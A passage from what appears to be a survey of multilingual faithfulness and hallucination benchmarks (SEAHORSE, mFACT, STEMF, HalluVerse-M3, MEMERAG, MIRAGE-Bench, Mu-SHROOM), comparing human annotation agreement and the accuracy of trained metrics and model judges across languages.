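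Most summaries had only one rater. For a subset, Clark and colleagues collected two more ratings and found that pairs of raters agreed on attribution 73% of the time, ranging from 68% in Vietnamese to 81% in German. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.47, compared with 0.87 for the question on repetition. The typical attribution label is therefore one trained rater's judgment, and a second rater would disagree with it about a quarter of the time. Agreement in English was only 69%, which suggests that the task is hard in any language.

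The ratings are still good enough to train a useful metric. Clark and colleagues trained mT5-XXL, the model behind mFACE, to predict each rating from the article and summary. The table gives the correlation with human attribution ratings and then ROC-AUC.

| Metric | SEAHORSE test set | mFACE, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L against the article | 0.13 / 55% | 0.09 / 52% |
| Entailment model trained on XNLI | 0.43 / 78% | 0.34 / 74% |
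| Metric trained on SEAHORSE | 0.59 / 85% | 0.52 / 81% |
| Metric trained on mFACE | – | 0.52 / 82% |

The result in the last column is more impressive. Only five of mFACE's 45 languages are also in SEAHORSE, yet the SEAHORSE metric did about as well on mFACE as a metric trained on mFACE's own ratings. Aharoni and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.57, for their version of the mFACE-trained metric. The SEAHORSE metric had no ratings from the other 40 languages and so couldn't learn which of their raters were lenient, which means that what it learned about faithfulness probably does carry over to new languages. An average over 45 languages can still hide failures in some of them, as it did for the entailment model in Hausa and Yoruba.

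Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) later used SEAHORSE to test language models as judges. In *SteerEval*, they prompted small open models to rate the summaries in the five languages other than English. For attribution, the correlations between human ratings and those of Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse ranged from 0.22 in Turkish to 0.34 in Spanish. Correlations for Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were slightly below zero in every language. They rose to between 0.28 and 0.37 when the team instead calculated the probability the model assigned to each summary after an instruction to write a faithful one. Shifting the models' internal activations along the average difference between those for English and those for the other language raised the attribution correlations by at most 0.02.

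All of these are well below the trained metric's 0.59, although the comparison is inexact because that figure pools the languages. Much larger models might do better, but a team limited to a small model would get better results from training a metric on a few thousand human ratings than from prompting the model.

### mFACT: English labels in translation

Because human ratings are expensive, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, 2023) builds mFACT from existing tools for English. The method has five steps.

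1. Four English metrics score the article-summary pairs in XSUM. Two of them, DAE and QAFactEval, look for distortions of the article. QAFactEval, for example, generates questions from the summary and tries to answer them from the article. The other two, ENFS% and EntFA, look for additions, such as names that don't appear in the article.
2. The scores are put on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged, which gives a ranking of all the pairs.
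3. The top pairs become examples of "faithful" and an equal number from the bottom become examples of "hallucinated". The middle drops out.
4. Google Translate turns these examples into Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese.
5. In each language, a small multilingual model called BERT learns to tell the two groups apart. Its output, between 0 and 1, is the mFACT score.

On translated pairs held out from training, mFACT was 95.3% accurate, while a classifier trained on XNLI's entailment labels was 52.9% accurate, hardly better than guessing. But this test is easy, because it contains only the clearest cases and the correct answers come from the same four English metrics.

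Qiu and colleagues also compared mFACT with people's preferences between pairs of summaries and found a correlation of 0.45. A classifier trained on the English examples without translation reached 0.44, although it had scored only 64.2% on the translated pairs. By this measure, the translation step made almost no difference. The comparison is rough because it covers nine articles per language and agreement between raters was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.28).

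In Chinese, the English metrics caused more of the wrong labels than translation did. Qiu and colleagues checked 100 Chinese examples from the "faithful" group and found hallucinations in 13. The English metrics had misjudged nine of these, and bad translation caused the other four. The team warns that translation may do more damage in languages that translation software handles poorly, which are the languages where such a metric is most needed.

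mFACT is also weak on long articles, because its classifier accepts at most 512 tokens and cuts off the rest. The average article is longer than that in all six languages, ranging from 743 tokens in French to 1,647 in Vietnamese. If a summary mentions something from the end of a long article, mFACT can't find the support for it.

### Transfer between languages and added hallucinations

When a language has few example summaries, developers often train a model on another language first, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Qiu and colleagues found that this raises the summaries' scores on ROUGE, the usual measure, but makes them less faithful.

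They treated English as the low-resource language because the four original metrics work only in English. They trained one model on 1,000 English examples alone, and another first on the BBC articles in one of the other six languages and then on 1,000 English examples. The figures are averages over the six languages.

| Measure | English examples only | Other language first |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | 23.96 | 32.05 |
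| DAE (higher is more faithful) | 84.33 | 53.24 |
| QAFactEval (higher is more faithful) | 63.52 | 30.98 |
| Names missing from the article (%) | 16.82 | 41.45 |

The effect was much smaller when the team trained only adapters, small modules added to a model whose other parameters stay fixed. ROUGE-1 then rose from 30.25 to 30.96, and the share of names missing from the article rose from 33.29% to 35.07%.

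The switch of language may not be the cause. The second model had also seen far more openings of BBC articles, and mFACE's results suggest that such openings teach a model to add details even when the language stays the same. A model trained on only 1,000 examples may also copy more, which keeps it faithful. Separating these explanations would require a third model trained on as many English openings.

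As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose giving unfaithful examples less weight in training. A model normally learns by reducing its average error, or loss, over a batch of examples. Here, each example's loss is first multiplied by its faithfulness score *z*:

weighted loss = (1/m) × (z₁ × loss₁ + z₂ × loss₂ + … + zₘ × lossₘ)

where *m* is the number of examples in the batch. An example with a score of 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. mFACE's filter deletes doubtful examples, whereas this method keeps them all and lets the model learn a little from the bad ones.

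The team trained adapters on English summaries, with and without weighting, and used them directly in the other languages. mFACT scores are multiplied by 100.

| Language | mFACT, unweighted | mFACT, weighted | ROUGE-1, unweighted | ROUGE-1, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 39.62 | 43.16 | 29.59 | 31.24 |
| Spanish | 21.87 | 23.83 | 23.36 | 24.30 |
| French | 38.71 | 36.83 | 26.02 | 27.70 |
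| Hindi | 28.41 | 28.48 | 25.51 | 24.47 |
| Turkish | 33.24 | 34.91 | 17.22 | 17.16 |
| Vietnamese | 36.64 | 38.27 | 27.23 | 27.76 |
| Average | 33.08 | 34.25 | 24.82 | 25.44 |

The average mFACT score rose by little more than one point, with hardly any gain in Hindi and a loss in French, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as drastic. More encouragingly, the share of two-word sequences in the weighted model's summaries that don't occur in the article rose from 26% to 35%, so the model did not become more faithful simply by copying. In a blind comparison, people also preferred its summaries for faithfulness in all six languages, including French. With nine articles per language, it's hard to say whether the human judgements or the mFACT scores are right about French.

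mFACT gave very different scores to two summaries of a Chinese article about the Channel Tunnel. According to the article, carbon monoxide had poisoned 19 workers, one of them seriously, and the other 41 had gone home. The unweighted model wrote that one worker was poisoned and the remaining 41 went to hospital, which scored 0.12. The weighted model wrote that one worker was poisoned and 18 were injured, one of them seriously, which scored 0.78. This summary is closer to the article, but a strict rater could still object because all 19 were poisoned.

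### Judges that learn from their own examples

mFACT still depends on English metrics that someone had to build. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, tried to do without them. Their method, STEMF, trains a judge on material that a language model has produced itself:

1. The model summarises a WikiHow article. Each sentence of this summary counts as supported.
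2. It rewrites the article with contradictory instructions and summarises the new version. Each sentence of this summary counts as unsupported by the original.
3. It judges every sentence against the original article and explains its verdict. Only judgements that match the expected label are kept, and after a wrong one the model gets up to two more tries.
4. The model trains on the judgements that remain, and the process starts again with the improved model.

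In the best version, all the WikiHow articles were in English. To test whether a judge trained this way works in other languages, the team did use human labels. They tested five languages on MEMERAG's retrieval-based answers, Arabic on mFACE, and Italian on machine-translated English news summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts the judge accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects, so guessing would give 50%. Figures after training are averages of three runs.

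| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Gemma 2 9B, before | After | Qwen2.5-72B, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.6 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| French | 63.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| German | 57.9 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 76.1 |
| Hindi | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 76.7 |
| Spanish | 61.6 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 81.0 |
| Arabic | 64.2 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
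| Italian | 68.4 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 85.6 |

The weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved in every language. The stronger model, Gemma, gained almost 13 points in Hindi and a few in French, Spanish and Italian, but fell slightly in English, German and Arabic. The paper's main results, from a single run, show Gemma improving in English and German too. The falls in those two languages are small enough to be chance, but there is no reliable gain either.

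Training a judge on English articles improved its accuracy in Hindi more than training it on Hindi articles did. Across five starting models, English articles raised balanced accuracy by 7.8 points on average, a mix of seven languages by 6.2, and Hindi articles by 4.4. Alfano and colleagues explain that a model can only teach itself well in a language it already handles well. Including the test language in the training data was associated with better results if the model scored above 65% on a general exam in that language, and with worse results if it scored lower. Translating the test items into English first usually made judges worse, but in Hindi it improved all four models tested, by 0.7 to 4.1 points.

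So judges trained only on synthetic summaries work reasonably well in these seven languages, though the much larger model without this training was still better on average. All seven languages have plenty of text for a model to learn from, so success in Hindi, for example, is weak evidence that a judge would work in Hausa. Alfano and colleagues call for benchmarks in low-resource languages.

They also tried inserting an error directly into each correct sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised balanced accuracy by 7.2 points on average, compared with 10.6 for summarising a rewritten article. Small models were bad at inserting errors, especially in languages other than English.

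### HalluVerse-M3: naming the kind of error

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless relies on inserted errors. It took answers from an English question-answering dataset and summaries of English dialogues, and translated them into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish with Google Translate. Native speakers removed bad translations. A language model then inserted one error into each text, and people checked the results.

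The errors are of three kinds, and Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, an earlier dataset of biographical sentences, give examples of each:

- **Entity:** a sultan sent five ships to New Zealand during a famine, where the original has Ireland.
- **Relation:** an astronaut landed on the Moon *after* the Apollo missions, where the original has *during*.
- **Sentence:** a magazine described the film director Ingmar Bergman as the first director to discover life on Mars. The original calls him the greatest living director.

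Two native speakers per language compared the original and edited texts and labelled the type of error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. The annotators rejected many edits in Hindi and Turkish because the inserted error had made the text ungrammatical.

Abdaljalil and colleagues then gave the same pairs to 14 models and asked for the type of error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of them.

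| Task and language | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Phi-4 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, English | 88.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 77.9 | 65.5 |
| Answers, Arabic | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 61.5 |
| Answers, Turkish | 84.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 60.3 |
| Answers, Hindi | 81.2 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
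| Summaries, English | 80.2 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| Summaries, Arabic | 76.0 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 51.4 |
| Summaries, Turkish | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 50.2 |
| Summaries, Hindi | 71.6 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 |

The other seven models (GPT-4o mini, PaLM 2, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5) scored between DeepSeek-V2.5 and Mistral-7B in every row. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had also inserted the errors.

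These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would catch hallucinations in practice. Every pair contained an error, and the models were given the correct text beside the wrong one and only had to name the kind of change. They did not have to compare a summary with its dialogue, because the benchmark measures faithfulness against the original summary.

All 14 models did best in English and worst in Hindi, and Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that this is because models have less and poorer training data in Hindi. But the gap was similar for strong and weak models, at 7.0 to 8.8 points for answers and 8.2 to 9.4 for summaries. If weaker training in Hindi were the whole explanation, the gap would probably vary more between models. The Hindi items may also be harder, because of stilted translations or less clear-cut labels.

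The earlier dataset, *HalluVerse25*, supports this suspicion. Its sentences came from Wikipedia in each language instead of being translated, and most models scored higher in Arabic than in English. Phi-4's accuracy, for instance, was 69.4% in Arabic and 65.9% in English. The ranking of languages evidently depends on how the items were made.

Sentence-level errors were the hardest to classify. In Hindi summaries, GPT-4o identified 82.0% of entity errors but 59.8% of sentence-level ones. The lower score may reflect mislabelling rather than a failure to detect errors, because in HalluVerse25 GPT-4o tended to label sentence-level errors as entity errors. Failure to detect them would be a concern, since added information was the most common fault in MEMERAG's Hindi answers.

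### Finer labels, fewer languages

These projects record more about each text than mFACE did. SEAHORSE separates faithfulness from grammar, repetition and coverage, and HalluVerse-M3 distinguishes a wrong name from an invented statement. They also test newer models, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are already well behind the best available.

Studies of more recent models tend to be small. For *VoxSumm* (2026), a dataset of spoken news, three people per language rated 100 summaries by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in French, Korean and Amharic. Ratings were high in all three languages but tended to be lower in Amharic. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had two models judge the same 1,000 Bangla summaries by a small model. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25.5%. When five people checked 200 of the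 judgements, GPT-5.2 proved too lenient, giving high marks even to summaries with minor errors.

The finer labels cover fewer languages. SEAHORSE, mFACT, STEMF and HalluVerse-M3 together cover eleven, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The four projects therefore added no human labels in Hausa, Yoruba, Kirundi or Tigrinya, which mFACE had included.

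## MEMERAG: testing the judges of retrieval-based answers

A model that answers a question from retrieved passages may pick the wrong passage or merge facts from passages about different people. Summaries of a single article rarely contain such errors. Cruz Blandón and colleagues built MEMERAG to test how well judges catch them in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. The judges rate each answer one sentence at a time, and a MEMERAG score measures the judge's performance, not that of the model that wrote the answer.

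### Questions from MIRACL

The questions come from MIRACL, a collection for testing search systems in 18 languages. *Making a MIRACL* (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes how 31 hired native speakers read the first 100 words of random Wikipedia articles in their language and wrote questions that those words did not answer. A search system then fetched ten passages for each question from the same language's Wikipedia, and the annotators labelled each passage as relevant or not. The collection has about 77,000 questions and over 700,000 relevance labels.

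The procedure comes from Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), who wanted the questions in *TyDi QA* to come from people who did not yet know the answer. Someone who has just read the answer tends to reuse its wording, which makes the question unrealistically easy. Clark, Choi and colleagues also avoided translation.

MEMERAG adds answers and labels to these questions. Cruz Blandón and colleagues first used a language model to remove questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the president of Spain?", because passages from different years could support different answers. This removed 527 of the 9,782 questions. For each remaining question, they kept the five passages that a keyword search ranked highest. If none of the five was relevant, they replaced the last one with a relevant passage from further down the list.

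Every question therefore has at least one relevant passage, so the benchmark rarely tests how models respond when the search finds nothing relevant. Models sometimes still declined to answer. When asked which noble gas doctors use to treat cancer, one model replied in Hindi that the passages mentioned no such gas, and the annotator labelled this reply as supported.

Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3 wrote the answers. If any of the five models answered a question in fewer than ten words, the team dropped that question, which probably removed many simple ones about dates and names. They then drew 250 questions per language, 50 for each model, and split the answers into 2,322 sentences, ranging from 351 in Hindi to 563 in Spanish.

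The labels also give an error rate for each answering model, but these rates are hard to compare because no two models answered the same questions. For one model, 11.8% of the Spanish sentences and 41.4% of the French ones were unsupported. With 50 questions in each language, some of that difference may come from the questions.

### From a failed pilot to a flow chart

Cruz Blandón and colleagues began with a pilot in which three people labelled each sentence of ten English answers as "supported" or as one of several kinds of mistake taken from earlier work on summaries. The labellers agreed so rarely that the team cut the list to three kinds of mistake, but agreement was still only 0.45 on AC1, the statistic that is lenient when one label is rare.

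The team then made four changes. Annotators could now call a sentence "challenging to determine". They gave each sentence a coarse label (supported, not supported or challenging) and a fine label explaining it. Everyone followed a flow chart, answering the same questions in the same order. Finally, annotators chose the fine labels by number, because people had interpreted the names differently. Agreement on the coarse labels rose to 0.81.

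MEMERAG has ten fine-grained labels. A supported sentence can be a direct paraphrase, a logical conclusion or "other". An unsupported one can add new information, contradict the passages, attribute something to the wrong person or thing, shift a nuance, present an opinion as fact, reason wrongly or have some other fault. A nuance shift changes how certain or specific a statement is, such as by turning "may have caused" into "caused".

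In the main dataset, one native speaker labelled each answer, except for ten answers per language that three people labelled. Their agreement on the coarse labels was between 0.84 and 0.93, which the paper presents as evidence of high quality. But the ten answers in each language contain only 13 to 31 sentences. If the three annotators disagreed on just one of the 13 English sentences, agreement would be about 0.93.

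The extension MEMERAG-Ext provides better evidence, with 150 more questions per language and five annotators for every answer. All agreement figures below are AC1.

| Language | Sentences, main set | Coarse | Fine | Sentences, extension | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 226 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| German | 31 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 272 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Spanish | 20 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 276 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
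| French | 23 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 370 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 17 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 208 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Coarse agreement holds up in Spanish and Hindi but drops in the other three languages, most of all in French. Part of the drop may have occurred because the extension removed the answer "challenging to determine". The figures may also overstate agreement somewhat in both sets, because the annotators all started from the same hints. To save them time, a language model had highlighted passages that might support each sentence.

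The fine-grained labels are much less reliable. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute the disagreement among annotators to ambiguous guidelines and some subjectivity that no guideline can remove. Statements such as "added information is the most common fault in Hindi" therefore need caution. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, though, such as whether a supported sentence is a paraphrase or a conclusion.

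### Balanced accuracy

About two-thirds of MEMERAG's sentences are supported, so a judge that accepts everything would be right most of the time. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the share of supported sentences the judge accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects.

Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are supported and 30 are not. A judge accepts 63 of the 70 (90%) and rejects 15 of the 30 (50%). Its plain accuracy is 78%, but its balanced accuracy is 70%. A judge that accepts all 100 has a plain accuracy of 70% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

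The average can hide large differences between a model's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences. In French, GPT-4o mini accepted 87.2% of the supported sentences and rejected 60.3% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.7%. Llama 3.2 90B accepted 92.5% of the supported sentences but rejected only 33.8% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 63.2%. The next table gives the share of French sentences that each model judged correctly, for the six most common fine labels.

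| Human label | Sentences | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paraphrase | 182 | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| Logical conclusion | 151 | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Adds new information | 81 | 67.9% | 33.3% |
| Contradiction | 32 | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Nuance shift | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Wrong attribution | 20 | 35.0% | 20.0% |

Cruz Blandón and colleagues write that both judges struggle most with added information. The judges do miss it most often, but that is because it is the most common fault. They miss a much larger share of nuance shifts. GPT-4o mini missed 22 of the 30 nuance shifts, so a team that relies on such a judge would usually not learn that a model had turned a possibility into a fact.

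### What the annotation guidelines changed

Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested four judges with four prompts. The short prompt is only a question about whether the passages support the sentence. The others add an instruction to reason first, the rules that the human annotators followed, or both. The scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over the five languages.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.2 90B | Llama 3.2 11B |
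|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 59.7 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | 61.4 | 68.8 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Guidelines | 71.6 | 72.6 | 62.8 | 57.9 |
| Guidelines and reasoning | 71.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 61.6 |

With the short prompt, GPT-4o mini scored less than ten points above chance. The guidelines list what counts as unsupported, including any change in certainty or nuance. Adding them to the prompt raised the model's score by almost 12 points, and also asking for reasoning made no real difference. GPT-4o mini evidently had much of the necessary ability already but had been applying a looser standard than the annotators. The smallest judge, Llama 3.2 11B, gained more from being asked to reason than from the guidelines.

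Two details of the set-up may have affected these scores. The published prompts contain the passages and the sentence to be judged, but not the question or the rest of the answer. One English answer includes the sentence "She co-authored it with Simone Beck and Louisette Bertholle", and a judge has to infer from the passages who "she" is. GPT-4o mini also wrote a fifth of the answers, so it judged some of its own work.

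### Scores from later judges

The best of these scores, 72.6, is closer to chance than to a perfect score. Later judges have done better, though not uniformly. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, the larger Qwen2.5-72B averaged 77.8 across the same five languages. MiniCheck-7B, a checker trained only on English data, nearly matched Qwen in English, at 79.1, but scored only 66.1 in French.

In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) have the judge score each item from 1 to 10 on a list of questions instead of giving a single verdict. A language model writes these questions about faithfulness, such as whether the answer is more specific than the evidence. A very small neural network trained on MEMERAG's English labels then turns the scores into a verdict for items in any language. The averages below cover only German, French, Spanish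 and Hindi because English supplied the training labels.

| Judge | Short prompt | Guidelines | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 70.5 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.6 | 76.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 78.0 | 81.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The five judges' scores start ten points apart and finish within about one point of each other. The weakest judge gains most, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gains almost nothing. The judges may differ more in where they draw the line between supported and unsupported than in how well they understand the texts. Training on the English labels would then bring each judge's line closer to the one MEMERAG's annotators drew. The network also needs few labels, as scores levelled off once Sheth and colleagues had used 20% to 30% of the English training data.

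Results from November 2026 fit this reading. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested three models on MEMERAG. Balanced accuracy was 73.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1, 74.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and 69.0 for Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev's ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 81.0, close to Qwen's 82.0. Jev therefore ranks the sentences about as well as Qwen does, but its cut-off is less well placed, much like that of mFACE's entailment model in Japanese. Jev costs $0.08 per 1,000 sentences, compared with $5.01 for GPT-6.1.

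Surprisingly, GPT-6.1 scored no more than a point above the best judge of early 2025. The set-up partly explains this. Liu and colleagues ran the model at low reasoning effort and asked for a one-word reply. They also accepted a sentence only if the judge found it both supported and relevant to the question, which makes their scores stricter than the others. They scored single sentences, while Sheth and colleagues describe their items as whole answers with one label each. These differences make comparisons between studies much less reliable than comparisons within one study.

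Errors in the human labels also lower every score. If French labels are as lopsided in the extension as in the main set, an AC1 of 0.72 means that two annotators disagree on about 15% of sentences. That would happen if each of them independently got about 8 in 100 wrong. Suppose, then, that 4 of the 70 "supported" labels and 4 of the 30 "unsupported" ones in the earlier example are wrong. A judge that was always right would match 66 of the 70 and 26 of the 30, and would score about 90. A judge that scores 81 therefore still has room to improve, but one that scored 95 would probably have learned the annotators' mistakes too.

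### Native or parallel questions

With guidelines and reasoning, the four judges in the 2025 paper averaged a balanced accuracy of 72.4 in Hindi and 63.4 in English. It is more likely that the English items are harder than that these models understand Hindi better than English.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that judges most often disagreed with annotators over logical conclusions, wrong reasoning and nuance shifts. Logical conclusions make up 41.2% of the English sentences but 5.7% of the Hindi ones, while wrong reasoning and nuance shifts together make up 16.8% and 2.0%. Since the fine-grained labels are unreliable, these differences may partly reflect how the annotators in each language classified the sentences. Either way, the nine-point gap can't be taken as a measure of how well the judges handle Hindi.

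The drawback of native questions is that the five sets are not parallel, meaning they don't contain the same items in each language. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, states the general rule that comparing languages requires comparable samples.

Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Besides MEMERAG, they used Global-MMLU-Lite, which has the same exam questions in 23 languages, and asked the judges whether a proposed answer was correct.

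| Judge | MEMERAG, English | MEMERAG, Hindi | Exam questions, English | Exam questions, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 67.3 | 71.9 | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.8 | 74.6 | 89.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 97.3 | 96.1 |

All three judges do better in Hindi than in English on the native set, but the order reverses on the parallel set. The tasks also differ, because an exam question tests what the judge knows, whereas MEMERAG supplies the facts in its passages. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that MEMERAG's Hindi items are easier, but a team that saw only the MEMERAG scores could wrongly conclude that its judge was safest to use in Hindi.

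Parallel items, unlike native ones, also allow a direct check of consistency across languages. Liu and colleagues counted how often a judge gave the same verdict on an exam answer in English and in another language. On average, GPT-6.1 did so 97.8% of the time and Jev 93.4%, but Jev's rate fell to 77.5% in Yoruba. In low-resource languages, Jev's inconsistency came mostly from accepting wrong answers it rejected in English.

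The argument for native questions is that translated ones may measure the wrong thing. *MultiLoKo* (2025) compares questions about local matters in 31 languages with questions translated from English. For the best models, scores on the two sets could differ by more than 20 points, and some languages looked much harder or easier depending on the set. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) finds that results on localised benchmarks agree better with local people's judgements (0.68) than results on translated ones do (0.47).

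Better translation may not solve this. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that studies comparing human and machine translation start from English content for both. Such studies can show that two translations rank models alike, but not that either can replace a native test.

None of this evidence comes from faithfulness benchmarks. A judge that is given the passages needs less local knowledge than a model answering from memory, so translated topics probably do less harm here, though the simpler wording of translations could still matter. MEMERAG's Hindi set is the better guide for a team choosing a judge for Hindi answers, since it tests every judge on the same Hindi items. The team needs parallel items to find out whether a judge performs worse in Hindi than in English. Cruz Blandón and colleagues recommend native benchmarks as a complement to translated ones.

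### MIRAGE-Bench: a ranking without human labels

MEMERAG covers five of MIRACL's languages. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) covers all 18, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba, by doing without human labels for the answers. It also ranks 19 models by how well they answer, rather than testing judges as MEMERAG does.

GPT-4o compares two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns these choices into a ranking. The 19 models form 171 pairs per question, which cost $5 to $10 to judge, so GPT-4o compared answers to only 100 questions per language. Thakur and colleagues then trained a cheaper substitute, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), to predict GPT-4o's ranking from features of the answers. These features include whether an answer cites relevant passages, whether an entailment model finds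 support for it, how fluent it is and how closely it resembles GPT-4's answer.

The substitute's ranking matches GPT-4o's closely. Their average Kendall's tau is 0.909, which means they put about 95% of the pairs of models in the same order. However, 17 of the 19 models had been used to train the substitute. In a harder test with four unseen models, its predictions explained 83% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores in Telugu, 7% in Russian and none in Japanese.

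A high tau shows that the substitute's rankings are close to GPT-4o's, but not that GPT-4o agrees with people. GPT-4o and GPT-4 ranked among the best models with GPT-4o as the judge, and the team acknowledges that the judge may favour models from its own family. A small Mistral model also rose to second place, above Llama 3 70B, after training on GPT-4o's answers. The team credits the quality of the training data, but a judge biased towards its own style would produce the same result.

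Faithfulness also has little effect on the ranking, while resemblance to GPT-4's answer has far more. When Thakur and colleagues removed the entailment and language-detection features, the match with GPT-4o stayed the same or improved in all seven languages they checked.

Other projects take the same shortcut. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such judges, lists studies that never compared their judges with human ratings. MIRAGE-Bench can still flag a model that replies in English to a Bengali question or cites irrelevant passages, because those checks don't depend on GPT-4o's judgments. For Yoruba, MIRAGE-Bench has 119 questions by native speakers, but no Yoruba speaker rated any of the answers.

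## Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA: marking unsupported words in 14 languages

MEMERAG's annotators labelled whole sentences, so readers still have to find the error in a flagged sentence. Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA mark the specific words that are wrong. Human annotators did the marking for Mu-SHROOM, and GPT-4o did it for PsiloQA. Both datasets cover the same 14 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi (Persian), Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish.

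### Answers from memory, checked against Wikipedia

Mu-SHROOM was a competition at SemEval-2025, part of a yearly series in which research teams work on the same language-processing problem. For each language, an organiser who knew it well read 200 Wikipedia pages, or 100 for Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi, and wrote one question per page (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). Each question had a definite answer, such as a number, a place or a name. Most languages have many questions that no other language shares. About three-quarters of the Hindi questions have no equivalent in another language, and the Czech ones all come from pages that exist only in Czech.

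Thirty-eight open models (ones that anyone can download) answered the questions, several times each with different settings. The organisers chose one answer per question. At least three annotators then highlighted whatever the Wikipedia page did not support, marking the fewest characters that someone would have to change or delete to make the answer correct. They could use other Wikipedia articles, but not other websites or their own knowledge. The test set has about 150 answers in each of ten languages and about 100 in each of the other four.

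The organisers did not show the models the Wikipedia page, so the labels fall between faithfulness and factuality. Vázquez and colleagues define a hallucination as content that the reference does not support, which resembles a test of faithfulness. But the models had no source to be faithful to, so the labels record whether their answers from memory were correct, judged against Wikipedia.

The annotators therefore have to mark a true detail, like the steel deck at Marrow Ferry, if no Wikipedia article mentions it. This probably happens more often in languages with a small Wikipedia, where more true details are missing.

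Because of this set-up, a detector can score well on Mu-SHROOM by recognising false facts, without being good at comparing an answer with a particular document. Checking RAG answers requires that comparison, which MEMERAG tests more directly.

### Intersection over union, with an example

Mu-SHROOM's main measure is intersection over union (IoU), which shows how closely two sets of marked characters match:

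IoU = characters in both sets / characters in at least one set

Suppose the page says that a bridge opened in 1931 and carries two lanes, and a model writes:

> The bridge opened in 1934 and carries four lanes.

Most annotators mark "1934" and "four", which makes 8 characters. The score then depends on what the detector marks.

| Detector marks | Characters in both sets | Characters in at least one | IoU |
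|---|---|---|---|
| "1934" and "four" | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| "1934" only | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| "in 1934" and "four lanes" | 8 | 17 | 0.47 |
| The whole sentence | 8 | 49 | 0.16 |

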